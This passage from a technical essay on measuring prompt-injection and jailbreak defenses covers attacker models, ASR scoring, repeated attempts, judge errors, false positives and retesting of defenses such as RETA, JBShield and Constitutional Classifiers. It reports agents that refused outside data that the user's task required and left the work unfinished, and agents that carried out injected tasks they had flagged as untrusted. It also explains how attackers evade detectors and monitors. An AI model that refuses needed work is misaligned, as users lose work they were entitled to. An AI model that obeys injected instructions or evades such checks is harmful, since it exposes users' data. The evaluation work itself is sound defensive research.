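The choice of attacking model also mattered. According to the July version, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though they used three times as many battles. Their attacks were also very different from those in existing benchmarks. Models with average-looking overall scores sometimes had a serious weakness in one scenario. In the ICML version, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the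 time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The uncertainty ranges for that scenario are wide, at 36–80% and 1–30%, but they don't overlap.

### Whether such attackers are realistic

A company might object that nobody will attack its filter this way. The search by Nasr and colleagues received the filters' confidence scores after every attempt, and a real service would hide those scores. Two of the three programs that attacked Gemini used output probabilities, and some runs made more than 100,000 queries. Shi and colleagues deliberately left out protections such as rate limits and monitoring. A 90% attack success rate under these conditions does not mean that 90% of real attacks will succeed.

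Security researchers reply that a defense shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance or lack of patience. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and submit queries. They also see no point in artificially limiting the attacker's computation, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for defenses that would take an infeasible amount of computation to break, as good encryption does, but not for those that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day.

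The experiments suggest that attackers often need less knowledge and money than the objection assumes. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually got past MELON on one model with no information that the defense was there. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack on each of seven defenses took between 14 and 46 queries. These medians exclude the cases that the search never solved, but a person could send that many queries by hand.

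Only one attacker has to find an attack, because people who couldn't have found it themselves can then copy it. Shi and colleagues concentrate on injections that work across many conversations, because someone who has built one can send it to many users with little effort.

A test can still include limits that real attackers face. Suppose a service closes an account after ten blocked messages. An attack that succeeds on the 46th attempt, after 45 blocked ones, would need five accounts, and the evaluator can work out what they cost. The limit helps less if the attacker can practice elsewhere. Someone planning a prompt injection can set up a copy of the same agent, develop the attack in private and send the victim only the finished version.

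Filters can still help, even if a determined attacker can get past them. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful but limited, and say they can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, PIGuard stopped every attack that used a familiar template. That is valuable if most attackers paste in published text, but the agent also finished far fewer user tasks.

A second layer can help more if it works differently from the first. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors. But when Shi and colleagues added a warning to the specially trained Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate in the calendar scenario fell to 6.2%. The rate was 94.6% with the training alone and 10.8% with the warning alone on Gemini 2.0.

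The right attacker for a test therefore depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. If each fraudulent message does limited harm and most users try only once, the company can reasonably choose a filter by its performance against casual attackers. If a single success could expose a customer's passport number, or if one working attack could spread to thousands of people, the company should choose a filter by its performance against an informed attacker.

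## Scoring the results

A scoring rule has to match the attacker the company is worried about. The same record of successes and failures can give an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% or 14%, depending on how the tester combines the results.

### Three families, one hundred cases

Suppose a tester runs 100 cases against the company's filter, each once as a misspelling, once as a paraphrase and once inside a document. The misspellings succeed in 5 cases, the paraphrases in 8 and the documents in 10.

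| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 successes in 300 attempts | 7.7% | How often does an attacker succeed who picks a family at random? |
| Worst family | 10 successes in 100 attempts | 10% | How often does an attacker succeed who always uses the best single family? |
| Cases broken by at least one family | 10 to 23 of 100 cases | 10–23% | How many cases fall to an attacker who tries all three families on each? |

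The last result is a range because the totals don't show whether the families broke the same cases. The result is 10% if the ten cases broken by documents include all the others, and 23% if no two families broke the same case. Finding the exact figure requires the case-by-case record. Suppose it shows that three cases were broken by all three families, three by only paraphrases and documents, and eight by a single family (two by misspellings, two by paraphrases and four by documents). The total is then 14 cases, or 14%.

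*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule when it tests several attacks together, counting a case as a success if any of the attacks works. This represents an attacker who uses the best attack for each case. It is usually the right score for a determined attacker, and unlike the mean, it doesn't fall when the tester adds attacks that fail. Adding a fourth family that never succeeds lowers the mean from 7.7% to 5.8% although the filter hasn't changed, while the share of broken cases stays at 14%.

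The score also depends on whether it counts cases or attack goals. If the 100 cases are five versions of each of 20 goals, the 14 broken cases could belong to as few as three goals or as many as 14, so an attacker can reach between 15% and 70% of the goals.

Average success rates don't measure how much harm each success does. In CAISI's tests, the attacker's goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately, because a serious attack may need attention even if it rarely works.

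With only 100 cases, small differences between families may be due to chance. If 10 of the 100 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 5.5% to 17.4%. In the example, documents succeeded in seven cases where misspellings failed, and misspellings succeeded in two where documents failed. If the two families were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the tester can't be confident that documents are the bigger problem.

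### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try again. If each attempt at a case succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A filter that stops 98% of attempts may still fail against most people who try 50 times. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 64%.

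The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. That is reasonable if the attacker keeps sending the same text to a model whose answers vary at random. But a filter with a fixed rule will block the same text every time, so resending a blocked message doesn't help. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets closed will do worse.

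A success rate measured over many attempts per prompt isn't comparable with one measured over a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had an attack success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each prompt and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the second produced one answer per prompt. An attack that works only 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

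Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. An earlier study had sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B and reported an ASR of 31% with one answer per prompt. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study reached 88% with about 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered prompts 50 times each, with the model set to answer more randomly than usual, and got 83%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts weren't really harmful, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could come from the extra attempts. A fair test of a new attack should therefore also send the unaltered prompts the same number of times.

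### Why 25 attempts raised the average only to 80%

When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rate stayed well below 100% because 57% is an average over tasks of very unequal difficulty. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the formula predicts that at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The following invented rates produce about the same result as CAISI's.

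| Task | One attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 100% |
| D | 6% | 79% |
| E | 1% | 22% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Tasks A, B and C almost always succeed the first time, so repetition adds very little. Nearly all of the increase comes from task D and task E, and task E is still unlikely to succeed after 25 attempts. The correct procedure is to apply the formula to each task and then take the average:

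average success = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

This is never higher than the formula's result for the average p, and it is lower whenever the tasks differ in p and k is greater than 1.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts improved much more slowly, roughly according to a power law:

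−log(average success) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. The improvement is slow because a small group of prompts has very low success rates. Once the easy prompts have succeeded, the average depends almost entirely on the hard ones. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law because every prompt succeeded within the allowed attempts, leaving no very hard prompts to slow the average down.

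Testers would like to use such patterns to avoid running thousands of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, run n attempts per prompt, estimate how the success rates vary between prompts, and predict the ASR for a larger number N:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) · (n/N)^α

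The exponent α is small if many prompts have success rates close to zero. With α = 0.4, for example, an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts would rise to about 84% after 1,000. The paper's abstract reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points when predicting the ASR after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline, although its introduction gives the error as 1.25.

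These predictions depend on an assumption about prompts that never succeeded during the test. The method assumes success rates follow a beta distribution, which leads to a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the rates follow a different distribution and that the ASR doesn't follow a clean power law. A hundred attempts can't distinguish a prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts from one that works once in a million, so a report should label such predictions as estimates and list them separately from measured results.

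The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In tests by Feng, Liu and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes characters did worse than a trained attack program on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A table of single-attempt results would have ranked the two in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying. Testers can avoid this by reporting the ASR at, for example, 1, 10 and 50 attempts.

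### A contest against thirteen models

A large public contest shows how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the success rate per goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week contest, in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved ordinary software tools, 15 involved programming and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. They used four scenarios in a trial round and left those out of the final scores.

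In each scenario, contestants wrote a prompt injection for one fixed place in the data, such as an email or a code comment. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. In nearly all scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action and a model judge scored the answer, though nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

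The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13 of them, or 35%. Either comparison would be a reasonable basis for choosing Opus for an agent, but 0.5% and 35% give very different impressions of how safe it is.

The two figures also show how uneven the scenarios were. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect contestants to break about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 35%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios. Contestants may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others, which would lower the expected percentage.

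The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could watch the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The published ASRs are per attempt, so they count every unsubmitted attack as a failure, even if it worked.

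The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the scores. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other criteria and counted toward its published attack success rate. A company that cares about stolen data whether or not the user notices should use the 16% figure.

After the contest, the team ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, so a test set of attacks collected against weak models can give a strong model a perfect score. Many attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the model they had originally broken, so running a stored attack only once can underestimate the danger.

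Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. But the rates average over contestants of very different ability, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mainly uses the results to compare models, and notes that more capable models were not always more robust. Comparing models is a safer use of the data, since most models faced a similar number of contestants.

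### Zero successes

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the measured ASR is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. To find a 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the success rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

For n attacks, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
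|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A success rate of 3% per attempt would be high for an attacker who can try again. At that rate, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 78% of the time. To show that this chance is below 1%, the tester would need about 15,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

Papers often report a zero without a bound. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested a small Llama model on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. The ASR was 4.24% for the original model, 0.91% after one kind of extra training and 0.00% after a further stage. The paper gives a confidence interval for every result in the table except the 0.00%. The percentages fit a test of 330 cases, which would put the upper bound for the last model at about 0.9%. The last two models then differ by only three successes. If they were equally robust, the chance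 that all three successes fell on the first of them would be about one in eight, so this is weak evidence that the further training helped.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a hundred failed misspelling attacks don't show how well the defense handles paraphrases. The bound also holds only if the trials are independent, and a hundred versions of one template may be closer to a single trial.

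In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack on an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded in less than 10% of cases with no defense and 0.0% with the PIGuard filter. An adaptive attack on the same filtered agent succeeded in 8.2% of cases. More runs of the fixed attack would have pushed the upper bound on its success rate closer to zero without revealing this weakness.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge's errors have a much larger effect when the tester allows many attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts. If the tester tries each case 50 times and counts it as broken if any attempt is reported as a success, about 40% of cases will seem broken even if the defense never fails.

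*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in real tests. Its team ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used a common model judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out answers that seemed harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of these answers. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the scores agree on this.)

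The team then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. For answers from one Llama model, the area under the ROC curve for the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack (0.5 is random guessing), so no threshold would have made it accurate.

The sample contained only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, not the plain refusals that any judge should recognize, so these results don't show that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. But the flagged answers determine the ASR. The problem was worst for Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and so gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each ASR by the share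 of flagged answers that were really harmful.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each case instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, ten flagged answers will include at least one harmful one about 92% of the time. The mistakes may not be independent, though, since a judge that misreads one answer will probably misread similar ones. It is better for a person to check the flagged answers.

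A model judge can accept an answer that contains nothing useful. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested model judges on answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of the punctuation answers, and two large open models accepted 60–90% of the opening phrases. These judges graded correctness, not harmfulness, but an attack program that searches for high scores could find similar weaknesses in a safety judge.

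Because of this risk, Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand. If a judge guides the search, a different judge should decide the final result, and people should check a sample of its decisions for each attack and each target system.

When the attacker's goal is a specific action, a program is harder to fool than a model judge. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program to score AgentDojo because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model judge. But AgentDojo's automatic check failed in some cases in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, who had people decide appeals. Contestants have little reason to appeal a success they were wrongly given, so the organizers of such a contest also need to check some of the successes.

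### False alarms and unfinished work

A defense with a low ASR is of little use if it also stops people from using the system. Debenedetti and colleagues use two scores to measure how useful an agent remains. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.

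Suppose an agent has a benign utility of 75% and produces these results in 100 attacked cases.

| | Attacker reaches the goal | Attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 4 | 55 |
| User's task not completed | 6 | 35 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 10% and utility under attack is 55%. In 35 cases, the attacker failed but the agent didn't complete the user's task either. The agent would probably have failed at about 25 of the 100 tasks without an attack, so some attacks may have disrupted the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal, which the ASR alone would not show.

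In the *AutoDojo* test, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Nasr and colleagues measured a similar loss with PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Protect AI filter reduced that model's utility by the same amount. A company would have to decide whether stopping simple attacks is worth losing more than a third of the agent's useful work.

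For a filter on a public chatbot, the main problem is false positives, and even a low rate can produce many of them. Suppose the chatbot receives one million requests, 100 of them malicious, and the filter detects 90% of the malicious requests with a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

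Only 90 of the 10,089 blocked requests are malicious, or about one in 112. The same filter would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests, where about 99% of blocked requests would be malicious. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but malicious requests are far rarer in real traffic. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

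Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged requests. If the filter refuses every request it flags, nearly 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If it sends them all to an employee who needs a minute to review each one, the reviews take about 168 hours. A second filter could check the flagged requests first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the false alarms to about 100 but would also lower the number of malicious requests caught from 90 to 81. Two filters trained on similar data are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms could be much smaller.

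Counting alarms per account can also help. With this filter, someone who sends 50 malicious requests will trigger about 45 alarms, while a typical customer who sends 50 harmless ones will trigger one or none. The company could use this difference to find persistent attackers, but some of their requests would get through first. Customers who regularly write about fraud for legitimate reasons might also trigger many alarms, so the company should test this method on real customers' traffic.

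### What a report should state

The table lists what readers need to interpret a score, with invented entries for the filter tested at the start of this section.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows the filter's design, sees refusals, can send any English text, has one attempt per family |
| Cases | Five versions of each of 20 goals, written after the filter's release |
| Result without the defense | 81 of 100 cases broken by at least one family |
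| Rule for success | The chatbot writes a message that a customer could mistake for one from the bank |
| Judge | A model decides, and people recheck every reported success and 100 reported failures |
| Results by family | Misspellings 5%, paraphrases 8%, documents 10% |
| Combined result | 14 of 100 cases broken by at least one family, with a 95% interval of 8.5–22% |
| Cost at the same threshold | Blocks 1% of ordinary requests and 12% of harmless requests in the same three forms |
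| Not tested | Other languages, conversations over several turns, repeated attempts |

For an agent, the report should give benign utility and utility under attack instead of the percentages of harmless requests blocked. It should also include the coverage table and, for an adaptive attack, the search budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their code. Readers usually can't correct a bad comparison unless the testers kept detailed records. Testers should therefore store the case, family, attempt number, output and verdict for every attempt, so that someone concerned about a different attacker can calculate a different score. They can publish these results without publishing working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had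 failed on every closed model. They shared the full set of attacks only with the British and American government institutes.

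## Testing a repaired defense

When testers report attacks that get through, the obvious repair is to train the defense on them. This turns the attacks into a new fixed list. In the earlier example, ten of the forty wordings got past the filter. Suppose a tester finds four of the ten and the company retrains the filter on them. If the new filter blocks those four and otherwise behaves as before, the attack success rate (ASR) on a retest with those four drops from 100% to 0%. But the other six wordings still get through. One blind attempt now succeeds 15% of the time instead of 25%, and an attacker who can search all forty still always succeeds.

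Retraining may also improve or worsen how the filter handles other wordings, and a retest limited to the four attacks can't detect that.

Generating many new attacks by machine doesn't necessarily help. He and colleagues trained Qwen on injections from a program that was rewarded for each success. Once the program found an injection that worked, it kept writing close variants, so its examples clustered around two templates. This helps explain why the training made the model more vulnerable to one unfamiliar family of attacks. The average ASR of five held-out fixed attacks did fall, but two of the five use the program's templates, so they were no longer unfamiliar to the model.

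### A retest in six steps

1. Freeze the repaired defense, including its prompts and thresholds, and write down what counts as a success.
2. Run the old attacks, both those that broke the previous version and those it stopped. Any success means that the repair is incomplete or has opened a new gap. A perfect result is only the minimum.
3. Attack the repaired version afresh. The attackers should know how the repair works and have at least the budget that broke the previous version. They should also run their attacks without the defense to confirm that the attacks work.
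4. Try perturbation families that the developers did not use in making the repair.
5. Let outsiders try, with full information about the defense and a reward for success.
6. Measure false positives and completed user tasks again, at the same thresholds as in the other steps.

If the company changes the defense after any of these steps, the tester restarts the retest with new attacks, because the developers have seen the old ones. Each round uses up some of the attack families that the developers haven't seen, so the tester shouldn't reveal them all at once.

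### Training on more varied attacks

He and colleagues designed their own defense, RETA, to avoid the clustering they had found. A program again writes injections and earns a reward when one works, but it earns a further reward for using a new strategy. Another model summarizes the strategy behind each injection, and the system reduces these summaries to a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. A judge then scores how well the dictionary explains a new injection, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (completely). For a score s,

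diversity reward = 1 − (s − 1) / 4

A familiar strategy therefore earns no extra reward, even if its wording is new. Every 50 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary to include successful strategies that had scored 1 or 2, so repeating them no longer earns extra reward.

The evidence for the diversity reward alone is modest. The team trained a fresh model on each of five successive batches of attacks and tested each model against an unfamiliar attack. With the diversity reward, the unfamiliar attack's success rate fell from 50% after the first batch to 20% after the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The drop with the reward was large, but the final rates differed by only five percentage points.

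In the next stage, the agent trains on all the successful attacks. It earns rewards for ignoring the injected task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning that derives each action from the user's request. The strongest adaptive attack still succeeded in 50.0% of cases against agents trained only on fixed attacks. Training on the program's attacks lowered that rate to 17.5%, and the complete method lowered it to 7.5%.

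The retest followed several of the six steps. The team trained on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested on the four original AgentDojo settings. It ran six adaptive attacks against the finished agents, with 40 cases for each model.

| Result | Qwen, undefended | Qwen, RETA | Llama, undefended | Llama, RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR of six adaptive attacks | 32.1% | 2.9% | 14.2% | 3.8% |
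| ASR of the strongest attack | 57.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Cases broken by at least one attack | 57.5–100% | 7.5–17.5% | 35–85% | 5–22.5% |
| User tasks completed, no attack | 61.9% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% |
| User tasks completed, adaptive attacks | 57.5% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 49.2% |

The ranges in the third row come from the results for each attack, which don't show whether different attacks broke the same cases, so an attacker who tried all six might have broken more than a fifth of the cases on Llama. The samples are also small. The 7.5% is three cases out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 20%.

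RETA's designers did all this testing themselves, on two small models and with fairly weak attacks. A harder test would use outside testers with a larger search budget, or attacks spread over several sessions, which the study left out.

In some of RETA's remaining failures, the agent's reasoning correctly identified the injected task as untrusted, but the agent carried it out anyway. In others, the agent refused to use outside data that the user's task required, so it stopped the attack but left the work unfinished. On Qwen, MetaSecAlign let more adaptive attacks through than RETA did, but it completed 69.2% of user tasks under attack, compared with RETA's 55.8%. Reasoning before each action also made RETA slower. Without an attack, Qwen took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per task with RETA as without it.

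Google's training of Gemini 2.5 also used machine-generated attacks. Shi and colleagues took successful injections from their three attack programs and had another program turn them into many thousands more. They paired these with safe responses, which they got by giving the model the warning against revealing private information. The retest used new tools, conversations and private data, but the same three attack programs. It therefore tested whether the training worked on new tasks and against a new search for injections by those programs, but not against an unfamiliar type of attack.

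The team also combined the training with the warning. The table gives TAP's ASR in the calendar scenario for all four combinations.

| | Gemini 2.0, without this training | Gemini 2.5, with this training |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 94.6% |
| Warning | 10.8% | 6.2% |

The warning accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered the ASR by about 89 points on Gemini 2.0 and 88 on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5's ASR was about 5 points lower than Gemini 2.0's in both rows. That difference doesn't measure the effect of training alone, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable, which Shi and colleagues think made it easier to attack in ordinary language.

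These figures come from one scenario and one attack program, tested by the model's own developer. The utility test for the trained model was its score on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, where it matched other leading models. A general ranking is a poor measure of how much the warning interferes with legitimate requests. A tester could measure that by giving the agent tasks in which the user wants to send private information to someone they trust.

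### Checks on a model's internal state

Some defenses look for signs of an attack in the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. JBShield computes a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score from these activations and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its designers reported an ASR of 0% against an adaptive attack, but Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the designers didn't describe the attack in detail.

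Requiring two high scores makes false alarms less likely, but an attacker then has to lower only one score. Derya and Sunar tested this on Llama 3 8B with a program that adds tokens to a harmful request. They ran the program with different objectives, using 100 requests for each.

| Objective of the attack | Toxic score still high | Jailbreak score still high | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
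| Stop the model refusing | 92.8% | 100% | 6 |
| Lower the jailbreak score | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Lower the toxic score | 0% | 100% | 47 |
| Stop the model refusing and lower the toxic score | 0% | 100% | 47 |

The last two objectives did equally well over all 100 requests, but the paper reports 50.0% and 53.4% because it leaves out requests for which the program produced no candidate. The weakness was therefore mainly in the toxic score, and combining the objectives added little in this comparison. JBShield can also alter the model's activations to make harmful answers less likely. With this protection, the combined attack had an ASR of 30.7% by the paper's count.

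Derya and Sunar also tried a simple repair, recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt. This changed its thresholds and scoring but not the rule that required two high scores. They ran a new attack on each version, and the ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

Their more ambitious repair, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), replaces that rule. It measures how closely the activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three of the model's layers and the last five tokens. This gives a profile f of 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV compares the profile with those of ordinary harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones, using a distance that allows for how much the 15 numbers usually vary together:

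distance = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here μ is the average profile of a group and Σ is its covariance matrix. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. Plainly harmful prompts pass, so the model itself must refuse them.

RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell to 81.1%. The test favored RTV because Derya and Sunar had designed it after studying the unusual profiles that this same attack produced.

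They then gave a new attack full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. The best version succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. Nearly all the attempts stopped the model from refusing, but most couldn't also make the profile look harmless. According to the paper, this is because the change that prevents a refusal also makes the profile less like that of a harmless prompt. The attack used 13 times as many steps on average as the one against JBShield. Many of those steps were spent on failed attempts that ran close to the 600-step limit, while successful attacks averaged 181 steps.

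The 7% applies to attacks that add optimized tokens. RTV did much worse against some jailbreaks in fluent language, even though nobody had adapted them to it. It missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, a program in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request, and 28% from AutoDAN, which also writes readable jailbreaks. JBShield missed 23% of the PAIR prompts and 3% of the AutoDAN prompts. Across nine older kinds of attack, RTV detected about 90% on average and JBShield about 95%, although JBShield had the advantage of examples from each kind.

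A missed prompt might still fail to get a harmful answer, so these figures aren't success rates. But they suggest that a real attacker would switch to ordinary language before attempting the more demanding search. A fair retest would adapt PAIR to RTV and measure how many of its prompts get harmful answers. It would also use testers who hadn't designed the repair and include other models, since all these results come from Llama 3 8B.

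### Checks in layers

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) puts three checks around a chatbot. The first compares a request with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks. The second compares it with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. If the request passes both, the chatbot answers, and the third check compares the answer with about 900 stored answers to successful jailbreaks.

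The system also repairs itself by adding a request to its stored jailbreaks when the final check catches something the earlier checks missed. Starting with no stored examples, it raised its detection rate for requests from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Detection improved quickly for fixed templates but less for PAIR and TAP, whose wording varies more.

The system gets this feedback only from attacks that the final check catches. Among prompts that produced harmful answers from the chatbot ChatGLM3-6B, 13.7% got past the request checks, and the final check caught only 15.9% of those. The system would therefore have received no feedback from about five out of six attacks that the request checks missed. The feedback it did receive would come from attacks whose answers were most like those it already had on file.

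With its stored knowledge, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of the jailbreaks aimed at that chatbot. But that knowledge covered at least four of the ten attack types in the test, so the result largely reflects performance on familiar types of attack.

For an adaptive test, the designers had a model replace words in each request with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once the request no longer resembled the stored jailbreaks. Of 1,440 requests, 232 (16.1%) got past the first check, 48 (3.3%) also got past the next one, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. Without rewording, 4.9% had succeeded.

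An attacker who can paraphrase can still send the original request, so GuardrailAgent isn't safer against that attacker. The fall from 4.9% to 1.4% is a sign of a poor attack. The search optimized only for passing the first check, and ignored the next check and whether the request still worked. Only 42% of the paraphrases that passed the request checks produced a harmful answer, compared with 71% of the originals. A better search would include all three checks and the chatbot's answer in its objective.

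Chang and colleagues did all the testing themselves, on older chatbots they chose for their weak safety training. The system blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests. It also delayed every answer by about 10 seconds, which many users of a public chatbot would notice more than the false alarms.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's layered defense, which uses one classifier for requests and another for answers. The developers write a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, and models use it to generate training examples. To cover a new threat, the developers can change the constitution and generate new data without waiting to collect attacks. The answer classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, and the request classifier also checks for attempts to get around the answer classifier.

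The original answer classifier evaluated answers in isolation, so a passage could look harmless if its meaning depended on an earlier message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the conversation. It also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the chatbot's activations. A first stage that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that needs more. The complete system uses a fortieth of the computation of a version that runs the second-stage classifier on everything.

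Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

That result is different from an ASR of 0%, because an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would count as a failure. The measure suits a threat in which the attacker needs a long series of detailed answers, but not one in which a single answer does the damage. The hours add up to roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The strength of this evidence depends on what the testers knew about the classifiers and what they stood to gain by succeeding.

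The system appears to inconvenience few users. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 requests in a million. At the rate in its test, GuardrailAgent would block about 16,000 harmless requests in a million, although the requests in that test were probably very different from the production traffic.

### Guarantees

A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Derya and Sunar mention erase-and-check as an example for language models. This defense runs a safety filter on the input and many shorter versions of it, and blocks the input if the filter flags any of them.

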